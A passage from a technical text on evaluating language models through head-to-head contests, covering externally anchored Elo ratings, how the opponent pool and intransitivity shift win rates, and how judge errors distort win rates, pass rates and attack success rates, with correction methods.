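Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, anchor their ratings outside the group of models. They had language models play chess against Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill levels. The lowest level has an estimated rating of 250 on chess.com, a website for human players, and each further level adds 125. These ratings stay fixed. The evaluators then look for the rating R at which the model's expected total score equals its actual one:

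Σ (S_i − E_i(R)) = 0

Here S_i is the result of game i (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss), and E_i(R) is the score the Elo formula predicts for a player rated R against the opponent in that game. The final rating includes 35 extra points because the models always play Black, which is a slight disadvantage.

The best model tested this way, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting, had a rating of 758. The average chess.com player is rated 611, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen 2839, and a program that picks legal moves at random −122. Adding 500 points to o3's rating would now make it wrong, because it would imply better results against Dragon than o3 achieved. A new language model can also be added without changing o3's rating, since the two don't have to play each other.

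However, the rating is only as reliable as its link to the engine's levels, and no single rating fits all of o3's results well. o3 scored 71.9% against the engine level rated 750 and 3.0% against the level rated 1375. Separately, these results imply ratings of about 950 and 800. Both are above the published 758, so o3 must have done worse against some of the weaker levels than its rating predicts. Kolasani and colleagues count timeouts and similar failures in these games against the model, which may be part of the explanation.

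Unlike human players, the models could also ask for a list of legal moves, and they did not see the earlier moves of the game. The chess.com scale is also relative, so if all its players improved equally, their ratings would not change. The engine's estimates date from 2020 and the average of 611 from November 2025, so the comparison assumes that the scale did not shift between those dates. An external anchor ties a rating to another population, which is useful if readers know what members of that population can do. Most people have some idea of how well an average club or online player plays, but almost nobody knows what level of skill 1200 points in CodeClash represents.

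### The case for relative scores

Supporters of relative scores can accept all of this but argue that there may soon be no alternative, because fixed tests saturate quickly. Marro and colleagues note that models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A model scored 93.3% on the problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, as soon as they came out.

Marro and colleagues expect that writing harder tests will eventually stop solving this problem. They describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer reliably do at least one of four things: write questions that challenge the best models, check a proposed reference answer, assess a whole solution, or tell whether a question is difficult or merely ambiguous. A pass rate needs a criterion that someone can apply, so each of these failures undermines it.

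Contests between models can continue for longer because the human judge's task is easier. A person may be unable to confirm that every step of a fifty-page proof is right, but may need only a few minutes to check one alleged error in it. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, people check only alleged errors. Contests also don't require anyone to define the top of the scale in advance.

There is evidence that the resulting scores predict new results and roughly agree with other rankings. Marro and colleagues fitted their model to part of the data and used it to predict the winner on questions left out of the fit. Its predictions were right 92.2% of the time, against 64.6% for always predicting the more common outcome. The solver ratings also ranked the eight models much as three recent mathematics competitions did, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. Henniger and Poesia report rank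 correlations between 0.69 and 0.84 with five established benchmarks.

Human judgement provides another argument for relative scores. Chatbot Arena voters who like neither answer can vote "both are bad", the platform's closest equivalent to a failing mark. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that never changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise, since it also appears on easy prompts and among votes by the same person on the same pair, so people had apparently become harder to please. Their comparisons were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

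So an absolute verdict is not necessarily stable. Across the whole platform, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models had improved a great deal. Someone who read that share as a failure rate would have concluded that they had not improved. Chen and colleagues were able to remove most of the drift in the standard by using other unchanged models as a reference. This reduced the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes for the average unchanged model from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19. A relative rating also needs an unchanged reference if it is to show progress.

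These are good reasons to run contests between models, but the contests do not measure a model's absolute level of ability. The Token Games has no highest possible rating because its scale has no fixed points, so its ratings cannot show how much a model can do. The correlations cannot show this either, because a rank correlation compares only the order of the models. It would be just as high if every model had scored thirty percentage points lower in the competitions. Marro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their definition of a correct answer, which they call "explicitly relative" to the critics, the judges and the effort available for checking. Stronger critics might therefore refute an answer that current critics accept.

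### When a ranking is enough

A ranking is enough when the decision is which model to use, not whether to use one. A company that has decided to give a job to one of three similarly priced models only has to know which does the job best. A developer who wants to replace a model with its successor can ask which wins more often. Researchers who can study only two models closely can take the top two. In each case, adding a constant to every model's strength would not change the choice. The ranking is a good guide only if the contests resemble the work that the model will do.

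The constant matters when someone has to judge whether the best model is good enough, whether it can do something dangerous, or how much models have improved since last year. Suppose that in a security test one defender stops 99% of attacks and another stops 98% of the same attacks. Their log-odds differ by 0.70, or about 122 Elo points. Two defenders that stop 60% and 43% are about the same distance apart. The better defender is the right choice in both pairs, but it lets through 1% of attacks in the first pair and 40% in the second.

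## How the opponent pool changes the win rate

A ranking can be enough for choosing between two models, but the order may depend on which opponents they played. Suppose model i plays a share w_j of its contests against opponent j and wins a fraction p_ij of them, counting a tie as half a win. Its win rate is

W_i = Σ_j w_j · p_ij

where the shares w_j add up to 1. A win rate is therefore a weighted average of head-to-head rates, and the composition of the opponent pool supplies the weights. The models determine the head-to-head rates, but the evaluator determines the weights.

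Evaluators have chosen very different opponents. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) compares earlier game-based tests. In team games, MAgIC tested models against GPT-4, LLMArena against GPT-3.5, and AvalonBench against bots. A 60% win rate would mean something different in each.

### How a ranking can reverse

In this invented example, models A and B face the same mixture of weak and strong opponents.

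| | Against weak opponents | Against strong opponents | Pool 80% weak | Pool 20% weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 42% |
| Model B | 75% | 45% | 69% | 51% |

In the first pool, A's win rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, nine points ahead of B. In the second, the weights are swapped and B leads by nine points. When half the pool is weak, both models win 60% of the time. Each model's head-to-head rates are the same in all three pools.

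Changing the opponent pool can change a model's win rate substantially, even if a single strength rating per model describes every result perfectly. A model rated 1200 should score 76% against opponents rated 1000 and 24% against opponents rated 1400. Its win rate is 66% if the weaker opponents make up 80% of the pool and 34% if they make up 20%.

But a reversal cannot occur if each model has a single strength and both face the same pool. If A is stronger than B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A the higher chance of winning against every opponent, so A also has the higher average win rate under any set of weights. The reversal requires an interaction between model and opponent, meaning that A's advantage over B depends on the opponent. In log-odds, A is 1.10 ahead of B against the weak opponents and 0.65 behind against the strong ones, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires the two differences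 to be equal.

Fitting ratings to the results does not remove the problem, because in a balanced schedule the ratings follow the win rates and reverse too. A different problem arises if A plays mostly weak opponents and B mostly strong ones. Their win rates can then mislead even without any interaction between model and opponent, but evaluators can correct for this by comparing the models against similar opponents.

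Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, give a real example where the players cannot have changed. They ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each entrant divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever sends more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. An entry is a list of nine numbers, so the same two entries always produce the same result.

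The first tournament had 205 entries, all from people. The second had 207 from people and one from each of several language models. One allocation rose from ninth place in the first tournament to second place in the second. It scored 148 points in the first, 8.5 fewer than the third-place allocation, and both scored 172.5 in the second. Neither allocation changed, and they faced essentially the same opponents as each other, so the gap between them closed because the pool changed. The language models were not the only new opponents, since people could also change their entries between tournaments. Some of the rise in rank may also reflect the departure of better allocations.

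### Copies, departures and newcomers

Ordinary decisions about entrants can have the same effect as switching from a mostly weak pool to a mostly strong one, which few evaluators would do deliberately. The first row of the next table has three weak opponents and two strong ones, and each later row makes one change to that pool. A and B have the same head-to-head rates as before, every opponent gets an equal share of the contests, and the calculation leaves out contests between A and B. The newcomers in the last row are stronger than the existing strong opponents. A wins 10% of its contests against them, and B wins 25%.

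| Opponent pool | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three weak, two strong | 66% | 63% |
| Add two near-copies of a weak opponent | 73% | 66% |
| Add two near-copies of a strong opponent | 56% | 58% |
| Drop two weak opponents | 50% | 55% |
| Admit two still stronger newcomers | 50% | 52% |

Near-copies of a model in the opponent pool give its strengths and weaknesses extra weight in the win rate. A developer that enters several versions of a model can therefore change how other developers' models rank. In MathDuels, eight of the nineteen entries are four models, each entered at a high and a low reasoning setting. The two settings can differ greatly in strength, but they may still share habits in the problems they write. An evaluator could limit the effect by weighting each model family equally, instead of each entry.

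Dropping weak entrants that everyone beats lowers both models' win rates, but it lowers A's more because a larger share of A's wins came against them.

In author–solver contests, a strong newcomer also affects the existing models' results by writing tasks for them. In MathDuels, Xu and colleagues found that 27.6% of the two newest entrants' problems went unsolved by at least one of the three previously best solvers, compared with 8.0% of everyone else's. The newcomers were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both at the high reasoning setting, and the earlier solvers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5.

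The percentages are approximate because the number of newcomer problems in the paper does not match its stated thirty per model. They are also higher than a typical solver's failure rate, because a problem counts if even one of the three solvers fails it. The solvers' average failure rate on the newcomers' problems could be anywhere from 9.2%, if no two failed on the same problem, to 27.6%, if all three always failed together.

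If all nineteen authors wrote equal numbers of problems, adding the two newcomers would raise the share of problems that at least one of the three fails to solve from 8.0% to only about 10.1%. If the newcomers wrote half the problems, the share would be 17.8%, and the older models' solve rates would fall even though the models had not become any worse.

A newer model is not necessarily a better author. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an author rating of 1624, far above the other models' ratings, and the other models solved only 62.9% of its problems on average. GPT-5.4's author rating is 1473, only 46 points above that of the older GPT-5.2. At their low reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 have author ratings of 1208 and 1315, both well below GPT-5.2's rating at its high setting. A new model's effect on the other models' win rates therefore depends on its reasoning setting as well as on which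 model it is.

### Whether an opponent matters beyond its rating

If models do only slightly better or worse against particular opponents than their overall strength would predict, changing the opponent pool will raise or lower win rates but mostly leave the ranking unchanged. He et al. tested this with SocialGym, a collection of 22 games that involve bargaining, bluffing or hidden roles. Ten models played against each other, and the researchers used the results of 18 competitive games to give each model one overall rating. Each model had about 3,700 pairwise comparisons with opponents.

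The researchers sorted each model's opponents into those rated more than 30 points above it, those within 30 points and those more than 30 points below. They compared the model's actual win rate against each group with the win rate predicted from the ratings. The two were within two percentage points of each other for 21 of the 25 combinations of model and group. In a separate check, they refitted each model's rating using only the top three, the middle four or the bottom three models as opponents. The rating changed by 8 Elo points on average.

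The largest discrepancies were about four percentage points. GPT-4o won 38% of its comparisons with GPT-5-mini, the only model rated clearly above it, instead of the predicted 42%. Gemma3-4B won 51% against weaker models instead of the predicted 55%. Even if all 405 comparisons between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini were independent, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, so chance could explain a four-point gap.

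An interaction as strong as the one between A and B would have been easy to see. A and B have the same win rate in a pool that is half weak, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives them the same strength and predicts that each will win 82.5% of the time against weak opponents and 37.5% against strong ones. A actually wins 90% and 30% of the time, so each prediction is off by 7.5 points.

The SocialGym test combines all eighteen games and averages over groups of opponents, so a model's better and worse results can cancel out. A model could do better than predicted against one opponent at bluffing, do worse than predicted against it at bargaining, and still match the prediction overall. Rankings also differ between games, and Qwen3-1.7B comes first in three of them despite having the lowest overall rating. The test is therefore good evidence that a single strength rating per model can predict results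 across this broad mixture of games, but weaker evidence that it can do so in a contest with only one kind of task.

A model's win rate can still change a lot with its opponent. In Werewolves, a small group of hidden werewolves tries to eliminate the villagers, who vote each day on whom to remove. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against other models' villagers but only 37% when GPT-5-mini also played the villagers, a difference of about 455 Elo points. GPT-5-mini's unusual skill at finding werewolves can explain the drop without any special effect from the model playing itself. As a villager, it cast 77% of its votes for werewolves, while the weakest model cast 16%, less than half the rate expected from random voting.

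The main tournament had no self-play, so GPT-5-mini's werewolves never played against its villagers there. Even in a balanced round-robin, each model has a slightly different pool of opponents because it plays every model except itself, so the strongest model is the only one that never plays the strongest.

### Intransitivity

Interactions can also produce a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Results of this kind are called intransitive. A small version of Colonel Blotto with three states and six trips has one:

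- (3, 3, 0) beats (2, 2, 2) in the first two states.
- (4, 1, 1) beats (3, 3, 0) in the first and third.
- (2, 2, 2) beats (4, 1, 1) in the last two.

No ranking of three models can agree with all their results if they beat each other in a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If every pair plays the same number of games, each model has an overall win rate of 50%. A Bradley–Terry fit then gives all three equal strengths and predicts 50% for each pair, which is off by 20 percentage points.

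The ranking in such a group depends entirely on the pool. Suppose the evaluator enters C four times, the copies tie with one another on average, and every pair of entrants plays equally often. B's win rate rises to 62% because it usually beats C, A's falls to 38% because it usually loses to C, and each copy of C stays at 50%. B finishes first and A last, even though A beats B 70% of the time.

Changing the opponent pool can reverse the order of two models even when the results contain no cycles. In the earlier example, A and B both usually beat the weak opponents and usually lose to the strong ones, but which of them ranks higher still depends on the proportions of weak and strong opponents in the pool.

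In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles among twenty language models in five board games, including a free-style game whose rules the two players negotiated before they started. Each pair played each game three times. The researchers drew an arrow from the winner of each best-of-three match to the loser and searched the diagrams for loops.

| Game | Loops found | Models in the longest loop |
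|---|---|---|
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 93 | 17 |
| Free-style | 93 | 19 |
| Reversi | 79 | 17 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 79 | 19 |
| Chess | 8 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model's ability against one opponent does not carry over to others. The loops are weak evidence for this, because a single upset can create even a very long one. If seventeen models are ranked so that each beats every model below it, except that the last beats the first, all seventeen form one loop.

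Best-of-three matches also produce many upsets by chance. If one model beats a second in 60% of games, and the second beats a third in 60%, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the first beats the third in 69%. Despite this true order, the results of best-of-three matches among the three models will form a cycle about 19% of the time. If every game were a coin flip, the figure would be 25%.

The published win totals for Gomoku allow a rough estimate of how many groups of three models form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In any group without a cycle, exactly one model beats both of the others. A model with w wins beats w(w − 1)/2 different pairs of opponents, so adding this number up for all the models gives the number of groups without a cycle. The total is 1,035 of the 1,140 possible groups, so about 105, or 9%, form a cycle. Averaging the win totals over three round-robin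 tournaments, as was done here, tends to overstate the number of cycles. The Gomoku results are therefore fairly orderly, and chance could account for the cycles.

Chess has few loops partly because most of its games were drawn, and a draw adds no arrow. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, drew 17 of its 19 games in an average tournament. The low number of loops therefore does not show that the models' strengths in chess were more consistent.

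Human votes provide little evidence of real cycles either. Daynauth and colleagues applied Kendall's test, which checks paired comparisons for inconsistency, to Chatbot Arena and to their smaller, evenly balanced set of match-ups, and found no statistically significant inconsistency in either. They also looked at groups of three models in which the first won most of its contests with the second, and the second won most of its contests with the third. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order for 77% of the groups on Chatbot Arena and 57% in the smaller set. Because small majorities can easily arise by chance, a ranking can conflict with many head-to-head majorities even when the data show no clear sign of intransitivity.

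On this evidence, giving each model a single strength rating is a reasonable starting point, especially for a broad mix of tasks. With enough contests, an evaluator can add terms for particular opponents to the rating model to check whether a language model does better or worse against them than the single ratings predict.

### What to publish about the pool

Readers can judge how much a win rate depends on the opponent pool only if the evaluator publishes the exact version of each model in it, because the same name can cover different versions. He et al. list the exact checkpoint, or saved version, for each of their seven open-weight models, but they identify the three OpenAI models only by general names such as "gpt-5-mini", without a dated version.

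Reasoning settings are just as important. In MathDuels, Gemini 3 Flash has a solver rating of 1944 at the high setting and 1264 at the low one. That 680-point gap is larger than the gap between the best solver and most other entrants. The SocialGym paper reports its limit on response length and its reasoning settings, which were default effort for GPT-5-mini and thinking mode off for the Qwen3 models.

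The evaluator should also state how many contests each pair played, because these counts determine the weights in the average and show how much evidence supports each head-to-head rate. In SocialGym, each pair played six episodes of every two-player and two-team game, but the pairings were less even in three of the free-for-all games. The Token Games averaged six duels per pair.

The full head-to-head matrix, a table of wins, losses and ties for every pair of models, is the most useful of all. In author–solver contests, it should separate the two roles and show which points came from invalid tasks. With the matrix, readers can remove near-copies, look for cycles and recalculate the win rates with weights that suit their purpose. If A and B were defenders in a security test, an organisation that expected only skilled attackers could give the weak opponents a weight of zero. It would then choose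 B, with a win rate of 45% to A's 30%, even if the published ranking put A first.

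## How judging errors distort both measures

A head-to-head matrix records a judge's verdicts, some of which may be wrong. Running more contests does not correct for a biased judge, because the bias distorts win rates from a thousand contests as much as those from ten.

### From the true win rate to the recorded one

Suppose that model A truly wins a share p of its contests against model B, with no ties. When A has really won, the judge gives A the win with probability q1. When B has really won, the judge gives B the win with probability q0. A's recorded win rate k therefore includes the wins that the judge recognises and the losses that it mistakes for wins:

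k = p·q1 + (1 − p)(1 − q0)

If A truly wins 70% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time whichever model's answer is better, the recorded win rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. A's lead shrinks from 147 Elo points to 85. Gao, Xu and colleagues derive this formula in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024) for two models that answer the same prompt, though they swap the labels q0 and q1. They count an answer as truly better if an average human expert would prefer it.

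Collecting the terms in p gives k = (1 − q0) + p(q0 + q1 − 1), which is linear in p. When both accuracies are 80%, the slope is 0.6, so a true difference of ten percentage points appears as six. A model that won every contest would have a recorded win rate of only 80%, equivalent to a lead of 241 Elo points.

Unequal accuracies can produce the wrong winner. If q1 is 0.95 and q0 is 0.7, an even match gives A a measured win rate of 0.475 + 0.15 = 62.5%. The judge gives A a majority whenever A's true win rate is above 31%, so if the true rate is between 31% and 50%, A appears stronger when it is actually weaker. In an even match this judge is right 82.5% of the time, slightly more often than the judge with two accuracies of 80%, so a single accuracy figure would make it look like the better judge.

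Some judges favour whichever answer they see first, and evaluators can offset this by showing each pair in both orders. Gao and colleagues did this, but with one of three prompts, Gemini 1.0 Pro still agreed with the human verdict 80.2% of the time when people preferred one model of the pair and only 42.8% when they preferred the other. At those rates, if people preferred each model equally often, the judge would give the first a win rate of 69%. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to the judge easily recognising the stronger model's better answers but often missing the weaker model's occasional good ones. If so, a judge's accuracies depend on which two models it is comparing.

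#### Four debaters and seven judges

A debate benchmark shows how much the choice of judge can change a win rate. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) turns exam questions into debates between two models. One defends the official answer and the other argues for an alternative. A judge that does not know the official answer decides which side argued better, and the models then swap roles.

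Cao and Zhao ran the same tournament of four debaters under seven different judges. Each debater took part in 300 debates per tournament, and its published win totals give these win rates:

| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 70% | 59% | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 64% | 42% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 64% | 38% | 20% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 67% | 63% | 42% | 27% |
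| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the test questions | 56% | 56% | 49% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Six of the judges ranked the debaters in the same order, but the gap in win rate between the best and worst debaters was 57 percentage points with GPT-4o mini as judge and only 13 with the original Llama 3.1 8B. The standard error of each win rate is at most about three points, so chance cannot explain much of that difference. An inaccurate judge would narrow the gap in this way. There is little sign that judges favoured themselves, since GPT-4o mini won 64% of its debates both when it was the judge and when GPT-4o was.

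Mistral 7B failed as a judge because it did not return its verdicts in the required format. The software then defaulted to a win for the side defending the official answer. Every model defended that answer in half its debates, so the win rates in every pair were between 49% and 51%. In the formula, this is the case where q0 + q1 = 1 and the recorded win rate does not depend on p. Someone with only the win rates might have concluded that the four debaters were equally good. Separate win rates for the two roles would have exposed the fault, because nearly every defender would have won.

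### The same errors in a pass rate

For a pass rate, p is the share of attempts that truly meet the criterion, q1 is the share of real passes that the judge recognises, and q0 is the share of real failures that it recognises. Statisticians usually call q1 the true positive rate and 1 − q0 the false positive rate, which gives

recorded pass rate = true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

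The errors matter most near the ends of the scale. Suppose a solver solves 98% of its tasks, and the judge never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 2% of correct ones. The solver's recorded solve rate is 96%, so its apparent failure rate is about double the real one. No solver could score above 98% under this judge.

If the judge's two error rates are the same for every model, and q0 + q1 is greater than 1, the recorded pass rates are wrong but the models stay in the right order. If the error rates differ between models, the order can also be wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in security tests, where the attacker's pass rate is called the attack success rate. In its example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the recorded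 success rates are 46% and 60%.

Those figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the successes against the first system and 90% of those against the second, with false positive rates of 16% and 30%. If the second system were in fact safer, with a true success rate of 40%, its recorded rate would still be 54%. Replacing the judge with one whose error rates for the two systems are the other way round would then reverse the order:

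| | True attack success rate | Recorded by the original judge | Recorded by the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 50% | 46% | 60% |
| Second system | 40% | 54% | 40% |

The reversal in this table is hypothetical, but there is evidence that judges make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which judges, including GPT-4 and a set of fixed rules, often marked a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In a different study, researchers had to filter out responses that the judge had flagged even though they contained only a placeholder or an end-of-text marker.

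False positives also accumulate when an evaluator counts an attack goal as achieved if any of many attempts succeeds. If a judge wrongly reports success in 1% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. A system that resisted every attempt would appear to have failed on 39% of the goals, compared with 1% if each goal were attempted only once.

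For these reasons, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the judge's error rates separately for each system. They also point out that a judge's accuracy is undefined until someone defines what counts as success. The same judge would have different values of q1 and q0 when measured against two sets of human labels based on different definitions.

### Correcting the recorded rate

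An evaluator who knows the judge's accuracies can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (k + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

If the recorded win rate is 62% and both accuracies are 80%, the equation gives 0.42 / 0.6, which is the true win rate of 70%. The same equation corrects a pass rate. The accuracies have to be measured on contests with a trusted verdict, normally a human one, and the sample must contain enough real wins to estimate q1 and enough real losses to estimate q0.

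Gao and colleagues propose two methods that allow for the uncertainty in these estimates. Bayesian Win Rate Sampling applies the equation many times with slightly different inputs. Suppose the human labels include 70 wins for A, and the judge agreed on 56 of them. The true value of q1 is probably near 80%, and a Beta distribution, here Beta(57, 15), describes how plausible each value is. The method draws q1, q0 and k from three such distributions, calculates p, and repeats this 10,000 times for each judge. It then pools the results and uses the mean or the peak of the pooled distribution as the estimate.

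The uncertainty can be large. Suppose people also labelled 30 wins for B, and the judge agreed on 24 of them. The judge then decided 1,000 further contests alone and gave A 620 wins. The corrected win rate is 70%, with a standard error of about seven percentage points. If the hundred labelled contests were a random sample, the labels alone would also give 70%, with a standard error of only 4.6 points. The correction is therefore most useful when the labels come from other contests, although the judge's measured accuracies are then least certain to apply.

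The other method, Bayesian Dawid–Skene, can work without human labels. It extends Dawid and Skene's 1979 model for estimating the error rates of human observers. When several judges decide the same contests, the method treats the true winner of each contest and each judge's two accuracies as unknown, and estimates values that make the judges' pattern of agreement likely. Agreement alone cannot distinguish judges that are usually right from judges that are usually wrong, so Gao and colleagues start by assuming that accuracies above 50% are more plausible. Researchers can also add human labels for some contests or use them to set better starting assumptions.

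The researchers tested the methods on six collections of model outputs with human judgements. The table gives the average error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points, using the mean as the estimate. For the last three collections, they simulated two models with a true win rate of 80% and had no suitable labels from other contests.

| Collection | Uncorrected | Dawid–Skene, no labels | Dawid–Skene, labels from other contests | Win Rate Sampling, labels from other contests |
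|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 7.9 | 12.9 | 8.4 | 12.9 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 16.7 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| LLMBar (instructions) | 14.2 | 14.0 | – | – |
| LLMEval² (instructions) | 17.8 | 15.7 | – | – |
| MT-Bench (instructions) | 16.2 | 19.0 | – | – |

The corrections often helped, but they made the estimates worse on HANNA and, without labels, on MT-Bench. With human labels for contests between the same two models, both methods generally gave better estimates than the uncorrected win rate once people had labelled about 30% of the data, except for Win Rate Sampling on OpenMEVA-MANS. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of these errors is a poor guide to current models, but the reasons for failure still apply.

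A correction fails if the judge's accuracies on the labelled contests differ from those on the contests that need correcting. Suppose labels from another pair of models put both accuracies at 80%, but the true values for the current pair are 95% and 70%. If the current pair is evenly matched, the measured win rate is 62.5%, and the correction changes it to 0.425 / 0.6 = 71%, which is further from the true 50%.

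A weak judge makes the corrected win rate unreliable even if the judge's accuracies are known exactly. Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracies of 80.2% and 42.8% add up to 1.23. The equation divides by that sum minus 1, or 0.23, so an error of one point in the recorded win rate becomes an error of more than four points in the corrected one. The equation can also give impossible results. If both accuracies are 80% and the recorded win rate is 85%, the corrected rate is 108%, so at least one of the three inputs must be wrong.

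Another weakness of Dawid–Skene is that it assumes the judges make their mistakes independently of one another, given the true winner. The six judges for the stories and summaries were two models with three prompts each, and a model is likely to repeat some of its mistakes under a different prompt. When judges agree because they share an error, the method can overestimate their accuracy.

All these formulas assume two possible verdicts. If a contest can also end in a tie, the evaluator needs to know how often the judge mistakes each of the three outcomes for each of the others, which requires more labels.

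### Defective tasks that pass as valid

When models write the tasks, a judge can also accept a defective task as valid. If no model can solve it, the model that wrote it appears to have stumped its opponents.

An author that writes only sound tasks and stumps its opponent with 15% of them has a stump rate of 15%. Now suppose that 5% of its tasks are defective and impossible to solve, and that the opponent still fails on 15% of the sound ones. The real stump rate falls to 0.95 × 15% = 14.25%. But if the check misses all the defective tasks, the recorded rate rises to 14.25% + 5% = 19.25%. The author writes worse tasks and gets a better score. In general,

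recorded stump rate = v(1 − s) + m(1 − v)

where v and s are the validity and solve rates, as before, and m is the share of defective tasks that pass the check. A check that caught four out of five would bring the recorded rate down to 15.25%.

The same defects lower the opponent's recorded solve rate from 85% to 80.75%. That error is about the same size in percentage points, but it distorts comparisons less, because solvers that attempt the same tasks all lose about 5% of their solve rate and keep the same order. The false stumps, however, count for only one author and raise it above authors that write better tasks.

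A judging error also affects a model's score as an author more than its score as a solver, because the model writes fewer problems than it attempts. In MathDuels each model writes 30 problems and attempts about 530. One impossible problem that passes the check adds up to 3.3 percentage points to its author's stump rate and takes about 0.2 points off each solver's solve rate. The author's own solve rate doesn't fall, because it does not attempt its own problem. Ratings can exaggerate the effect further, because the estimated difficulty of a problem that nobody solves has no upper limit. Xu and colleagues add a mild penalty for extreme values to keep the estimates finite.

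Every puzzle accepted in the Token Games has at least one answer, the author's own, so a missed defect of this kind cannot occur there. If one could, the scoring rule would give the solver's point to the author, changing the difference between their scores by two points in one turn.

Security tests have a similar problem if the test set includes requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier set of 160 requests, each meant to break a provider's usage policy. They judged that answering the ten requests listed under political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly acceptable in two. An ordinary answer to an acceptable request then counts as a successful attack, even if the judge is right that the system answered.

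### Checks on verifiers and adjudicators

In MathDuels, the checking model, GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, excluded 11 of the 570 problems (1.9%). It did not check the 39% of valid problems (roughly 218) that every model solved, because no solver had disagreed with the author. If the author and all eighteen solvers make the same mistake, the wrong answer goes uncorrected and every solver gets credit for it. This raises every solve rate but has little effect on the ranking, so it distorts pass rates more than win rates.

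Xu and colleagues tested the checking step by repeating it on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with GPT-5.4 about whether to exclude a problem in 97.5% of cases. Nearly all the problems are sound, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two verifiers that each excluded 2% of problems at random would agree 96% of the time. The models disagreed on about ten problems, almost as many as GPT-5.4 excluded from the whole benchmark, so the exclusion of any particular problem could easily depend on which model does the checking.

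The verifiers were more reliable at choosing the correct answer. They selected the same answer for 99.4% of the problems that both kept. The researchers checked the two disagreements by hand and found that each verifier had been wrong once. When they sampled two more verdicts from each verifier and took the most common one, both mistakes disappeared.

Both verifiers are also contestants, so GPT-5.4 sometimes has to choose between its own answer and another model's. Its close agreement with Gemini makes a large bias towards its own answers unlikely, but both models could still make the same mistakes.

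Marro and colleagues tested their protocol by replacing the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn and recalculating the ratings. The ranking of models as authors never changed. The ranking of models as solvers was also unchanged with three of the replacements, including GPT-3.5. With each of the other five, two neighbouring models swapped places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.976 with the original.

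The rankings could hardly have changed much, however, because people decided so few cases. Only 61 claims went to them in the main experiment, and 44 of these were disputes about a solver's answer, compared with 1,897 results in the ratings. The experiment shows that the rankings do not depend on the human adjudicators, but it provides less evidence about whether a weak model adjudicates well.

A high rate of agreement would not answer that question either. When the model judges were unanimous about an alleged error in a solver's answer, they upheld the claim 566 times and rejected it 10 times. An adjudicator that upheld every claim without reading it would have agreed with 98% of those verdicts.

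In one dispute that Marro and colleagues reproduce, the solver had confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator and admitted the mistake during the debate. Five judges ruled for the author. GPT-3.5, a weak judge, wrongly ruled for the solver with a confidence of four out of five, apparently because it took the admission as a successful defence. The split vote sent the case to a person.

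The protocol can also miss errors that no critic points out. To estimate how many, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of answers to the same question that had both survived. It found contradictions between the answers in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. This count leaves out any pairs where both answers contain the same error.

The contradictions were much more common among weak models. They appeared in 14.5% to 18.3% of the answer pairs that included GPT-3.5, but in at most 0.4% of the pairs from any two of the four strongest models. Missed errors therefore raise weak solvers' pass rates more than strong solvers', which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

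### When a program decides

When a program does the judging, as in SWE-Duel or The Token Games, it applies the same rule to every model, regardless of writing style. But its tests can be faulty. If a test checks too little, it accepts a repair that leaves the bug in place, and the solver's pass rate is too high. If a test requires something the task didn't specify, such as one exact error message, it rejects correct repairs, and the author wins turns that it should have lost. These errors are again false positives and false negatives, so the same formulas apply.

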